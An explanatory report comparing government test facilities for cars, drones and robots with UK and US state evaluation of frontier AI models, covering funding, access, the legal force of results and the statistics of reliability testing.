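# Government test facilities for vehicles, drones and robots as precedents for state evaluation of AI models

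## What state test facilities are for

A state test facility is a site, laboratory or programme that a government runs, funds or designates for testing a technology. The United States has had one for car safety since the 1970s. Governments in Asia, Europe and North America later added tracks for self-driving vehicles, airspace for drones and courses for robots. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have also had public bodies that test the most capable AI models.

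*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News in November, contrasts government safety testing of cars with that of AI models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls. Government researchers then analyse the data, share it with the public and set national standards. With AI models, the AP wrote, safety testing "looks very different". Under President Joe Biden, the leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. In September 2026, President Donald Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

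The comparison is fair, but it combines two of NHTSA's functions. The agency crashes cars and publishes the data. A poor score may put buyers off, but the maker can go on selling the car, and American carmakers do not have to wait for a government crash test before selling a new model. The agency also writes safety standards, and no one may lawfully sell a new car that fails to meet them. The US tester of AI models has no binding standard to enforce against developers, and it gets access to unreleased models through agreements that developers were free to refuse.

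### Sites, sandboxes, methods and approvals

"Testing" can mean at least four things, and a single company that wants to deliver parcels by drone beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS) may need all of them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, has designated nine sites for testing drones, which it calls unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). According to the FAA's *UAS Test Site Program*, the sites offer clients flight-testing infrastructure and help them develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The equivalent for road vehicles is the proving ground, a closed or controlled road network where developers can test a vehicle at junctions and signals and in bad weather without endangering the public.

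A company that has flown well at a test site still has no right to fly over a town. If no general rule yet covers what it wants to do, the regulator can grant it an individual waiver. A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets chosen participants operate under relaxed or individually granted rules while the regulator watches. The FAA's BEYOND programme fits that description, though the FAA does not call it a sandbox. BEYOND grew out of a 2017 pilot programme with nine lead participants, all of them state, local or tribal governments, and eight of the nine signed up to continue, according to FAA's *Transportation Secretary Elaine L. Chao Announces Successful Completion of Drone Pilot Program* (2020). FAA's *BEYOND* lists among the programme's aims "working toward operating under established rules rather than waivers" and collecting data for performance-based standards.

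A standard test method is a document that specifies the apparatus, the task and the scoring closely enough that two laboratories testing the same machine should get comparable results. In the robot test methods of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards laboratory, a robot repeats a fixed task on a course of fixed dimensions, and anyone with the plans can build the same course elsewhere. A country can have a test track without having a standard method. There were no international test standards for self-driving vehicles when Singapore opened its test centre for them, as MDDI's *NTU, LTA and JTC Unveil Singapore’s First Autonomous Vehicle Test Centre* (2017), a government release, acknowledged. The country's transport authority therefore wanted the centre to develop testing requirements as well as host tests. The track has a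 rain simulator and a flood zone, and seven cameras send live footage to the authority.

Legal approval comes last, from an authority that can refuse it. The FAA's test sites help clients apply for special airworthiness certificates in the experimental category, but the FAA issues the certificates, and even a year of flying at a test site does not guarantee one.

Official announcements often fail to distinguish between these functions. Smart Nation's *CETRAN*, a Singapore government page about the same centre, mentions plans to "test, certify, trial and deploy" self-driving vehicles, although these four activities have different legal weight. NTU's *Centre of Excellence for Testing & Research of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the university that leads the centre, describes the university's part more exactly as research on how such systems should operate, testing requirements, and work towards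 an international standard. It also says that engineers use the track to test the most critical functions on a real road surface and, at the same time, to check that their computer simulations are correct.

### What a result can do

A test result is binding when the law attaches a consequence to it, such as permission or refusal to sell or operate the product. For example, if a car model fails the braking test that European law requires, its maker may not sell it there. A result is advisory when the developer, the regulator or the public may use or ignore it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes the US government's testing agreements with AI developers as "driving voluntary product improvements", so a company that learns of a flaw may choose whether to fix it.

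The law usually regulates vehicle makers in one of two ways. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker sells it. A carmaker in the European Union takes a new model to a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, whose approval holds in every member state. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the state checks afterwards. In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA later tests some of them and can order a recall.

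Self-certification has little in common with voluntary AI testing. An American carmaker legally declares that its vehicles meet a written standard, and it faces penalties if the declaration is false. A developer that lets NIST test its model under one of the voluntary agreements makes no such declaration.

A test facility with no power to approve anything may still shape the law, because regulators sometimes use advisory results to write rules. NHTSA's *Vehicle Research & Testing* says that studies at the agency's in-house laboratory support the development of federal safety standards, and that its analysis of defects supports recalls. The drone sites have a similar purpose, at least on paper. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites an FAA plan in which a key goal of the sites is to supply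 data for decisions about letting drones into shared airspace.

### The facilities

The table lists the facilities in order of age.

| Facility | Country | Year | What it tests | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle Research and Test Center | United States | By 1976 | Crash protection, crash avoidance, vehicle cybersecurity, suspected defects | NHTSA |
| NIST robot test methods | United States | Mid-2000s | Robots, at first those for emergency response | NIST |
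| FAA drone test sites | United States | 2014 | Drones, their operations and navigation procedures | Universities, states and other public bodies that the FAA designates |
| CETRAN | Singapore | 2016 (test centre 2017) | Self-driving vehicles | Nanyang Technological University, with the Land Transport Authority |
| Automated vehicle proving grounds | United States | 2017 | Self-driving vehicles | Ten designees, among them cities, universities and an Army test centre |
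| K-City | South Korea | 2018 | Self-driving vehicles | Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute |
| Fukushima Robot Test Field | Japan | 2020 | Drones, disaster-response robots, underwater robots | A public body in Fukushima Prefecture |
| BEYOND | United States | 2020 | Drone operations, especially BVLOS | FAA, with state, local and tribal governments |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | European Union | 2023 | AI and robotics for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities | Groups of research institutes and companies |
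| AI Security Institute (AISI) | United Kingdom | 2023 | Frontier models | UK government |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | United States | 2023 | Frontier models, foreign models | NIST, within the Commerce Department |

Several of these facilities and programmes developed in stages, so giving a single year for each is a simplification. Singapore launched CETRAN on 1 August 2016 and opened its test centre on 22 November 2017, although Smart Nation gives 2017 for the launch. Congress ordered six FAA test sites in a 2012 law. The agency chose the operators on 30 December 2013, according to Crowell's *Testing…Testing… FAA Selects Six Test Sites For Unmanned Aircraft Systems Research* (2014), and test flights began in 2014. The FAA added a seventh site in 2016 and two more in January 2026. BEYOND began as a four-year initiative in October 2020.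 Its first phase ended in 2025, as Daleo reports in the aviation magazine *Flying*, and in 2026 the FAA announced a second phase with places for eight more governments.

K-City, South Korea's test site for autonomous vehicles, has grown in stages. *Korea builds urban infrastructure for testing autonomous vehicles* (Jun, 2018) reported that it was completed in December 2018 on 360,000 square metres in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. Its builders were then aiming for cars that drive themselves but hand control back to a human in an emergency. By November 2025, a third stage had added complex city junctions, equipment that reproduces the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, and a simulation system, all for vehicles that need no such handover (Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport, 2025).

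The state's role in these facilities varies a good deal. NHTSA's own staff work in its laboratory, but it stands on the Ohio grounds of TRC Inc., an independent company that tests vehicles for paying clients. In South Korea, the telecom company KT built K-City jointly with a public safety authority and with the ministry's support. The U.S. federal government had a smaller role still in the American proving grounds. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) picked ten sites from more than 60 applicants, asking for capable safety planning and a willingness to share information. The department only designated the sites, which others owned, and brought them together in a "Community of Practice".

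### Frontier models and their testers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a journey, whereas a self-driving system only drives. A model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next. Newsday describes "frontier labs" as companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The term "frontier model" also appears in an executive order in the Federal Register of 5 June 2026, which has a section on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment".

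Britain and the United States set up their AI testing bodies within days of each other. The British government formed a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, while hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces to a 2023 executive order by Biden. Anthropic and OpenAI partnered with it in 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on Tuesday 3 June 2025 (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The second change followed a campaign by Trump against the word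 "artificial". Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026) recounts that the president signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre was called CAISSI by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

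The centre has kept evaluation as its central activity through both changes of name. Under its agreements, it tests models before developers release them, known as pre-deployment evaluation, and also assesses models already in use. In May 2026 NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the evaluators towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Under the same mandate, the centre is also responsible for guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, a task that no crash laboratory has.

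It is unclear how much the public learns from this work. The AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on certain systems no longer appeared. The centre has still made some work public, since NIST lists a draft guide under the CAISSI name that is open for public comment until February 2027. But that guide covers testing methods, while Congress asked about reports on how particular companies' models performed.

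### Four questions for every facility

A crash laboratory, a drone range and an AI evaluator have little equipment in common, but they can be compared by who funds them and what they can get access to. A publicly funded tester faces different pressures from one that charges the companies it tests. Access also varies. NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the maker, while CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can look for dangerous abilities the safeguards might hide.

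A test facility may depend on the industry, the government of the day or both. CAISI needs the developers' consent, and officials recently asked its leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to the former government officials who spoke to the AP. Facilities also differ in how their results are used. A result may decide whether a product goes on sale, help a regulator write a rule years later, or go to the developer as advice.

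## Who pays for the facilities

A government can pay for a whole test facility, share the cost with industry, let the facility charge its users, or give it an official title and no money. The choice affects what the government can ask for afterwards. An agency that runs a laboratory with its own staff can decide what they study and keep the data, as NHTSA can at its research laboratory in Ohio. An agency that pays half can write conditions into the grant. Where customers pay, they usually decide what to test and who sees the results, and the state gets only what its permits require those customers to report. A site that receives only a title owes the government little beyond what it promised when it applied.

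A blunter version of this is that whoever pays sets the research questions. That holds for some facilities and fails for others.

### Full state funding in Fukushima

The Japanese government paid for the Fukushima Robot Test Field as part of the coastal region's recovery from the 2011 tsunami and nuclear accident. *イノベーション・コースト構想（ロボットテストフィールド・研究開発拠点等整備事業）*, a fiscal 2016 budget request from the industry ministry (METI), proposed a subsidy to Fukushima Prefecture that would cover the entire cost of building the field and its research facilities.

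The Reconstruction Agency's *令和3年度行政事業レビューシート* (2021) puts spending on the subsidy at ¥2,065 million in fiscal 2018 and ¥3,901 million (about $36 million at the time) in fiscal 2019, the peak year. A small final payment in fiscal 2020 brought the three-year total to about ¥6 billion. The programme began in fiscal 2016, so the full cost may have been higher. METI had hoped to finish building by the end of fiscal 2017, but the Fukushima Robot Test Field did not open fully until 31 March 2020, according to the Fukushima Innovation Coast Framework Promotion Organization's *福島ロボットテストフィールド* (2025).

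The state still helps to run the test field. A national research institute, F-REI, owns it, and a public-interest foundation manages it under contract. According to METI's *福島イノベーション・コースト構想推進基盤整備事業*, the government budgeted ¥920 million in fiscal 2023 for running the field and promoting business projects around it. The budget was ¥1,050 million the year before.

The government paid for everything, and its stated targets were to complete the buildings and create a cluster of robot companies on the coast by fiscal 2020. It could have given the field a research programme instead. A ministry with those aims has more reason to attract many companies than to care which experiments they run. Fukushima Prefecture measures its results in a similar way. Its *福島イノベーション・コースト構想の推進のための取組* reports that the prefecture attracted 1,880 tests between July 2018 and March 2026 to the bridges, dams, rivers and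 mountains it offers to robot developers. That number covers sites across the prefecture, so it is a poor guide to how busy the test field has been, and it does not measure what anyone learned.

### Shared bills in Europe and Michigan

The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities have a combined budget of about €220 million over five years. The European Commission pays roughly half, and member states and the participating organisations pay the rest. The Commission chose the sectors through its funding, and the winning bidders then designed the services in each.

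The British government split the cost of its testbeds for connected and self-driving vehicles with industry. It committed £100 million in 2017 and asked companies to match it. It awarded its share through competitions, which let officials choose among a test track, a stretch of motorway and a set of city streets. Government and industry also set up a company, now called Zenzic, to coordinate the sites.

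Michigan gave $20 million in 2016 to the American Center for Mobility, a proving ground at Willow Run, and Toyota and Ford later contributed $5 million each. The federal government made it one of the ten designated proving grounds, but the designation came with no funding. Toyota and Ford were also likely to use the track. A carmaker that helps build a proving ground wants roads suited to developing its own vehicles, and these may differ from the roads a regulator would choose for finding those vehicles' failures.

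In all three cases, the public share of the funding gave the government influence over what was built. A construction grant gives it less influence over later experiments, because the company that books the track normally brings its own test plan.

### How the FAA's drone sites earned a living

The FAA's drone test sites had a government designation and charged user fees. State governments, universities and an airport ran them, and the FAA did not fund their general operations. Before May 2024, the law on the sites, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, gave them no budget but allowed them to take federal money from agencies other than the FAA.

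GAO found that the drone test sites were funded by user fees, state funds, federal research grants and commercial investment. NASA contracts were the largest source of income for some sites. NASA paid six of the seven sites to help test a traffic-management system it was designing for low-flying drones. The Coast Guard was also a customer.

Customers paid partly to get flying sooner. Each site held FAA certificates that let it fly in ways the ordinary rules did not allow. A drone maker could lease its aircraft to the site and fly under one of those certificates, while applying for its own might take much longer. By the time of GAO's report in January 2020, the sites had worked with more than 440 public and private users. They had logged 14,917 flights from April 2015 to the end of 2018. Virginia's site accounted for 4,379 of these and New Mexico's, which joined late in 2016, for 267.

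The annual total peaked at 6,008 flights in 2016 and fell to 2,788 in 2018, partly because of a rule the FAA introduced in August 2016. The rule let qualified operators fly drones of less than 55 pounds in daylight, at low altitude and within sight, without asking the agency each time. Many operators no longer needed a test site's certificate, so the unfunded sites lost some of the customers they depended on. The sites' business fell by less than the number of recorded flights, because they did not have to record flights under the new rule and some of them reported fewer but more complex projects.

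Five years later, the test sites' income was still unreliable. In 2024 Congress ordered a review of the FAA's research partnerships, and the National Academy of Public Administration published it as *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025). Site operators told the reviewers that they had room for more work, but they hesitated to hire staff or buy equipment because they could not count on the next year's fees. The sites were competing with one another and with NASA and military ranges, where customers need no FAA certificate. Some companies went abroad, where testing can be cheaper and quicker.

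### The Anti-Deficiency Act

The lack of money also restricted what the FAA could learn from the sites. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal agencies to commit money that Congress has not appropriated and, with narrow exceptions, to accept free services. FAA officials told GAO that the Act prevented them from directing particular activities at a test site without paying for them. The Act also prevented them from obtaining research data without paying, except for the operations and safety data that the flight certificates required.

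If a company spent a month at a site testing a sensor meant to steer its drone away from other aircraft, the FAA would receive records of the flights. The company would own the sensor results, and a confidentiality agreement with the site might well cover them.

Most site managers told GAO that the FAA's guidance lacked detail about which research to put first. They also wanted to know when the agency expected to allow operations such as routine flight beyond visual line of sight, because customers were reluctant to pay for tests of something that might stay restricted for years.

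The Act explains why the FAA could not order this work without paying for it. It does less to explain why the agency's plans were vague, since publishing a clear list of open questions commits nobody to spend money. The National Academy of Public Administration found that the FAA had last updated its public roadmap for drones in 2020, and that the document gave no clear direction on research. Two more detailed plans existed, but outsiders could not read them in full.

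### Matching funds, before and after 2024

Congress first funded testing at the sites in its 2019 budget, with $6 million in matching funds. A company chose a site and proposed a project on one of the FAA's listed topics, such as detecting and avoiding other aircraft or flying several small drones at once. If the FAA accepted the project, it matched the company's contribution. A typical project lasted a year and cost about $1 million.

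Between June 2019 and June 2024 the FAA made five calls for proposals and signed 35 contracts with 27 companies. The North Dakota site had the most contracts in the first four calls, with nine, followed by New York with six. The FAA received a research report from each project but did not have to publish it. Only three of the 12 projects in the first two calls led to a public report, compared with all 17 in the next two.

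U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–63* (2024), which reauthorised the FAA that May, made the matching funds a regular provision of $6 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2028. It requires the agency to divide the money equally among the test sites, regardless of how much business each attracts. Seven sites would have received about $857,000 each per year. The act also allowed up to two more sites, and in January the FAA (2026) named the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and the Indiana Economic Development Corporation, which reduces each site's share to about $667,000.

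The act also directs the FAA to develop requirements for the data that the sites collect and share, and to work out how to remove identifying details so that data can reach the agency more easily. This strengthens earlier law, which required the FAA to make sure the sites knew which data to gather. The sites must still protect their customers' proprietary technology and sensitive research.

The new money was slow to arrive. The FAA had published no call for proposals by April 2025, and a government shutdown then helped delay the first deadline from November 2025 to January 2026. The FAA's *UAS Broad Agency Announcement* lists 19 contracts from the 2026 calls, seven of which went to just two companies. Proposals for the next round are due on 18 December 2026.

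These funds still do not give a site a dependable income. The FAA's *UAS Broad Agency Announcement Program* offers them to companies that have a test site as a partner, so a site benefits when a company with an approved project chooses to work there. In 2025 the National Academy of Public Administration recommended that the FAA ask Congress for baseline funding, which would cover a site's basic running costs whether or not it had customers. The 2024 act did not provide this funding, and it ends the test-site programme on 30 September 2028.

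### When the FAA pays for research, and when it does not

The FAA's research budget gives it a say in what universities study. Since 2015 it has funded ASSURE, a network led by Mississippi State University that studies matters such as how badly a falling drone can injure someone. The FAA can send the network a research requirement, and the universities that take it on must match the agency's money dollar for dollar. Congress requires them to publish the results, and their confidentiality agreements with companies cannot override that duty.

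Some of the FAA's research questions come from ASSURE's researchers, who can submit short proposals that the FAA may turn into formal requests for research. The people who wrote the original proposal are often on the winning team.

The test sites have done similar work with FAA funding. In 2016 and 2017 the agency paid for six sites to take part in trials of equipment for detecting drones near airports. The results helped inform minimum performance standards for such equipment.

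GAO found that paying customers had studied a good deal of what the FAA wanted to know. In 2016, a user of the Virginia site tested ways to keep a reliable radio link with drones that would inspect gas pipelines beyond the pilot's sight. In 2017, a group in Texas flew an "intruder" aircraft into a simulated search-and-rescue operation to find out whether the drones' equipment would detect it and warn the others.

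The FAA had not commissioned these tests. The companies had a commercial reason to run them, because FAA officials had said that drones would need to detect and avoid other aircraft before the agency routinely allowed certain flights. A company that hoped to sell BVLOS inspections therefore had to work on detection and avoidance at its own expense. Because the FAA could refuse permission, it influenced research that it could not afford to fund, but this power did not entitle it to the results.

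Offering an official title with no budget also limits participation to organisations that can afford it. The governments that lead BEYOND projects receive no FAA funding and rely on what they and their industry partners can contribute in kind. The FAA sets overall goals and performance indicators, and each participant decides which problems to work on within them. The National Academy of Public Administration concluded that the lack of money made it harder to bring in local bodies such as police and fire departments. This made those bodies' questions about drones less likely to receive attention.

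### Budgets for testing AI models

The state evaluators of AI are publicly funded, but their budgets differ widely. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the AP report carried by ABC News. That ratio implies about $80 million for AISI, which has put its own funding at £66 million a year. CAISI's annual budget would cover about ten projects in the FAA's matching programme. Japan spent more than three times that budget on building the Fukushima field in fiscal 2019 alone.

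An evaluator's budget does not show all the resources a test uses. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), an evaluator can download the model and run it on its own or rented computers. AISI has had priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, so another part of the British state provides some of its computing. A closed model normally runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, and every test uses some of their capacity. The evaluator might pay the ordinary customer's price or the developer might waive it, and the headline budgets do not show which. The sums could be large when a model works for hours on a single task and the evaluator repeats the task many times.

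Free use of a model would be a contribution in kind from the company under test, like the resources drone companies bring to BEYOND. It need not bias the findings, but if the company withdrew it, the evaluator could be left able to afford fewer tests. Some developers would like the state to pay more. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Public money lets the two governments choose their own questions. CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons because of its mandate, and no developer has to commission the work. The FAA's test sites had less choice, because their customers decided what to fly. But CAISI has less influence than the FAA over the research that companies do for themselves. A drone operator studied collision avoidance partly because the FAA could stop it from flying, whereas an American AI developer does not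 need CAISI's approval to release a model.

With $10 million, CAISSI also has to leave some questions unstudied. The AP reported that some people think bringing its officials closer to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Funding won this way could also give the White House more say in which questions the centre studies.

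## How vehicles, drones and robots are tested

Robots, drones and vehicles need different tests largely because their most serious failures happen at such different rates. A laboratory can send a robot up the same staircase 30 times in an afternoon and count how often it falls. Fatal car crashes are far too rare to measure this way. American drivers travel about 92 million miles for every death on the road, so a self-driving car could be much more dangerous than they are and still not kill anyone during testing.

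### Robots on a plywood staircase

In 2005 NIST and the Department of Homeland Security began developing tests for emergency-response robots. Many bomb squads and rescue teams already owned robots but had trouble using them well, and they could not easily tell which of the manufacturers' claims were true. According to NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, each test has a fixed apparatus, fixed scoring, and a script for the operator and the test administrator. NIST's later *Ground Robot Tests* also defines a fault as any failure that stops the robot from continuing, such as a software problem at the operator's controls.

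The stairs test uses a staircase between two walls set 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 metres apart. The buyer chooses the width according to where the robot will work, so even a large robot is tested on the narrowest staircase if it may have to board an airliner. NIST makes many of its courses from a cheap, widely available wooden board with about as much grip as dusty concrete.

Before the test, staff weigh and photograph the robot and record its batteries, radio and attachments. An added arm can make a robot worse at climbing stairs, so a robot in a new configuration has to repeat the whole set of tests. An expert chosen by the developer then drives the robot from out of sight and earshot of the stairs, relying on its cameras and other sensors. The operator may practise beforehand. NIST says its tests "are not intended to surprise anybody", and it wants to record the robot's best performance.

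The administrator marks every repetition on a form. In a made-up example from NIST, a robot attempts a 45-degree staircase 30 times in 15 minutes and succeeds 27 times. It loses a track on the seventh attempt, flips over on the thirteenth and drops its camera on the twenty-eighth, but it still passes. The operator may spend up to ten minutes repairing a broken robot, using the tools in the robot's kit and no spare parts other than items such as tape and cable ties. Most tests take less than an hour, so a reliable robot can finish 20 to 30 of them within a week.

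Developers can keep a bad result private. The administrator then marks the form "abstained" and uses the same mark for a robot that never took the test. NIST advises buyers to treat an abstention as a failure if the job depends on the ability being tested.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes each trial with probability R, and no trial affects the next. The chance that it completes n trials in a row is Rⁿ. If a tester runs n trials and sees no failures, the confidence that the robot's reliability is at least R is

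C = 1 − Rⁿ

A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would complete ten trials in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and a worse robot would do so less often. Ten successes in ten trials therefore give about 89% confidence that a robot meets an 80% target.

NIST usually aims for 80% reliability with 80% confidence, for which eight straight successes would be enough. Its rules are slightly more forgiving because they allow some failures. A robot passes if it has no failures in ten repetitions. Otherwise it continues to 20 repetitions, where it passes with at most one failure in total, and then, if necessary, to 30, where it passes with at most three. A robot that is exactly 80% reliable has about a 19.5% chance of passing at one of the three stages, so these extra chances lower the confidence to about 80%, which is NIST's target.

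Repeated attempts make a pass even weaker evidence. The guide lets developers try a test as many times as they need, although every trial after the first must include 30 repetitions. Over three trials, the same robot would have about a 38% chance of passing at least once. Developers may improve the robot between trials, so a later pass may reflect a better robot, but a buyer should still check the trial number on the form.

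The formula also covers only the task the robot attempted. According to NIST, a robot that cannot complete the tests chosen for a mission will probably fail in the field, while one that completes them is much more likely to succeed. The claim about failure is safer, since a robot that passes may still meet smoke, rubble and irregular stairs in a real building.

### A safety case for an insurer's drone

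A drone that failed in one flight out of five would be too dangerous to fly over people, and nobody would test a safer one by flying it until it injured someone. The usual alternative is a safety case, which divides the danger into smaller events and gives evidence about each. The FAA generally requires a safety case when an operator wants to depart significantly from the ordinary rules.

GAO reported that an insurance company worked with the Virginia test site for more than a year on a safety case for inspecting damaged homes with small drones. The company wanted to fly them over people and beyond the operator's line of sight. The work involved dozens of experiments, including some on how to handle a sudden loss of power, which could drop the drone onto a roof or a person below.

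The arithmetic behind such a case is simple. Suppose a drone loses power once in 10,000 flying hours, falls on somebody in one of every 100 such failures, and causes a serious injury in one of every ten impacts. The expected rate is one serious injury in 10 million flying hours. Nobody could observe that rate in advance, but engineers can estimate the factors behind it by running motors until they fail, counting how many people are usually outdoors, and dropping drones on dummies. For example, users of the FAA's test sites have studied concussion from drone collisions.

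If the estimated risk is too high, the operator can reduce any of the factors, for example by adding a second battery or a parachute, or by staying away from crowds. In November 2018 the FAA approved the insurer's fleet for flights over people and beyond the line of sight anywhere in the country, but only to inspect insurance claims in sparsely populated communities. That restriction reduced the number of people a falling drone could hit.

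A calculation of this kind is reliable only if its list of hazards is complete and its assumptions about how they combine are correct. If the drones lost power mostly during take-off, when the operator and the homeowner were standing nearby, multiplying the average rates would underestimate the risk. The calculation would also leave out any hazard that nobody had thought of.

### The United Nations method for vehicles

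City traffic produces more combinations of events than anyone can list, so the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, which meets under the Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), combined several kinds of test. In June 2021 it adopted UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021) as a reference document for its working groups, though the document does not by itself bind carmakers. UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022) explains how to apply the method.

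People in the field call the method "multi-pillar". DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, lists the pillars as an audit, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, from an association that sets standards for the car industry, also includes a catalogue of scenarios and the monitoring of vehicles after they enter service.

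A scenario is a short description of a traffic situation, such as another car pulling into the lane ahead. To test it on a track, engineers choose the speeds, the gap, the road surface and the light. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h pulls in 15 metres ahead. If the self-driving car takes one second to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, it closes about 8 of the 15 metres before the speeds match. If the other car is doing only 20 km/h, the self-driving car would need about 21 metres, so it hits the other car.

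Track staff can run both versions with a soft dummy car and record the smallest gap or the impact speed. They also need a sensible pass mark. Even a careful human driver would have hit the slower car, so a collision in that run is weak evidence that the system is worse than a person.

**Simulation.** A scenario with five features that can each take ten values has 100,000 versions. Testing them all on a track, at ten minutes per run, would take almost two years of running day and night. Computers can simulate many versions at once and find the boundary between a near miss and a crash. The simulations rely on models of the car, its sensors and the other road users, and the results can be wrong if any of these models is wrong. Engineers therefore check simulations against runs on a track, as they do in Singapore. A simulator that gets the braking distance right may still poorly reproduce what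 a camera sees when low sun shines on a wet road.

**Road driving.** On public roads, developers usually begin with a trained operator behind the wheel who can take over. After each takeover, engineers can reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention and whether it would have crashed. Road driving also exposes the car to situations missing from the catalogue of test scenarios. But the operator prevents some of the crashes that would have been most informative, and the reconstruction depends partly on simulation.

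Auditors assess the manufacturer's safety management as well as the car. They read the company's records and question its staff about how it finds hazards, decides that software is ready for release and responds to incidents. Inspectors can watch only a small share of the manufacturer's tests, so they use the audit to help decide whether to trust the rest. An audit can reveal that a company has no procedure for checking software updates, but it cannot show that a car is safe, even if the company's procedures are excellent.

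Monitoring in service provides a check on the other evidence. If vehicles crash in situations that they handled well in simulation, the maker and the regulator learn that the simulation needs correcting, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

### 275 million miles without a death

A single run on a track can prove that a car has a fault, but good results are harder to interpret. If the car hits a dummy pedestrian at a clear crossing in daylight, testers don't need statistics to conclude that it is unready.

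If a car passes one difficult scenario 1,000 times without a failure, the formula gives 95% confidence that it fails in no more than about 0.3% of such encounters. If drivers meet that situation once in 10,000 miles, the car could still fail about 30 times in 100 million miles. Most failures would not kill anyone, but human drivers average only about one death over the same distance. The estimate also depends on how often the situation occurs on real roads, which track tests cannot measure.

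Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out in 2016 how much ordinary driving it would take to measure the death rate directly. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used the same formula as the robot testers and treated each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the target reliability per mile is 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Solving for the number of miles at 95% confidence gives

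n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) ≈ −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, all without a single death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At a lower confidence level of 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

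That calculation covers only the driving needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better takes much more. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the equivalent distances are shorter, at 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

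Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests, together with pilot projects and rules that change as evidence arrives. They still expected some uncertainty when the cars went on sale.

The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it treats all miles as equal and the car as unchanging. A developer that updates its software every few weeks is testing a slightly different system each time. Restarting the count after each update would make the task practically impossible, but adding all the miles together assumes that no update made the car worse.

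### What the driverless fleets have shown

Since 2016, Waymo has driven roughly the distance in the RAND calculation, with paying passengers. *Safety Impact*, the company's own data page, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring such cars, gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025. If Waymo has kept up its pace from the first half of 2026, it passed 350 million miles around the end of November.

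Other companies publish less, so nobody has an exact mileage for the industry. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated that autonomous vehicles had driven about 300 million miles in the United States by the end of 2025. It divided Waymo's mileage by Waymo's approximate market share, for which its estimates ranged from 49% to 68%.

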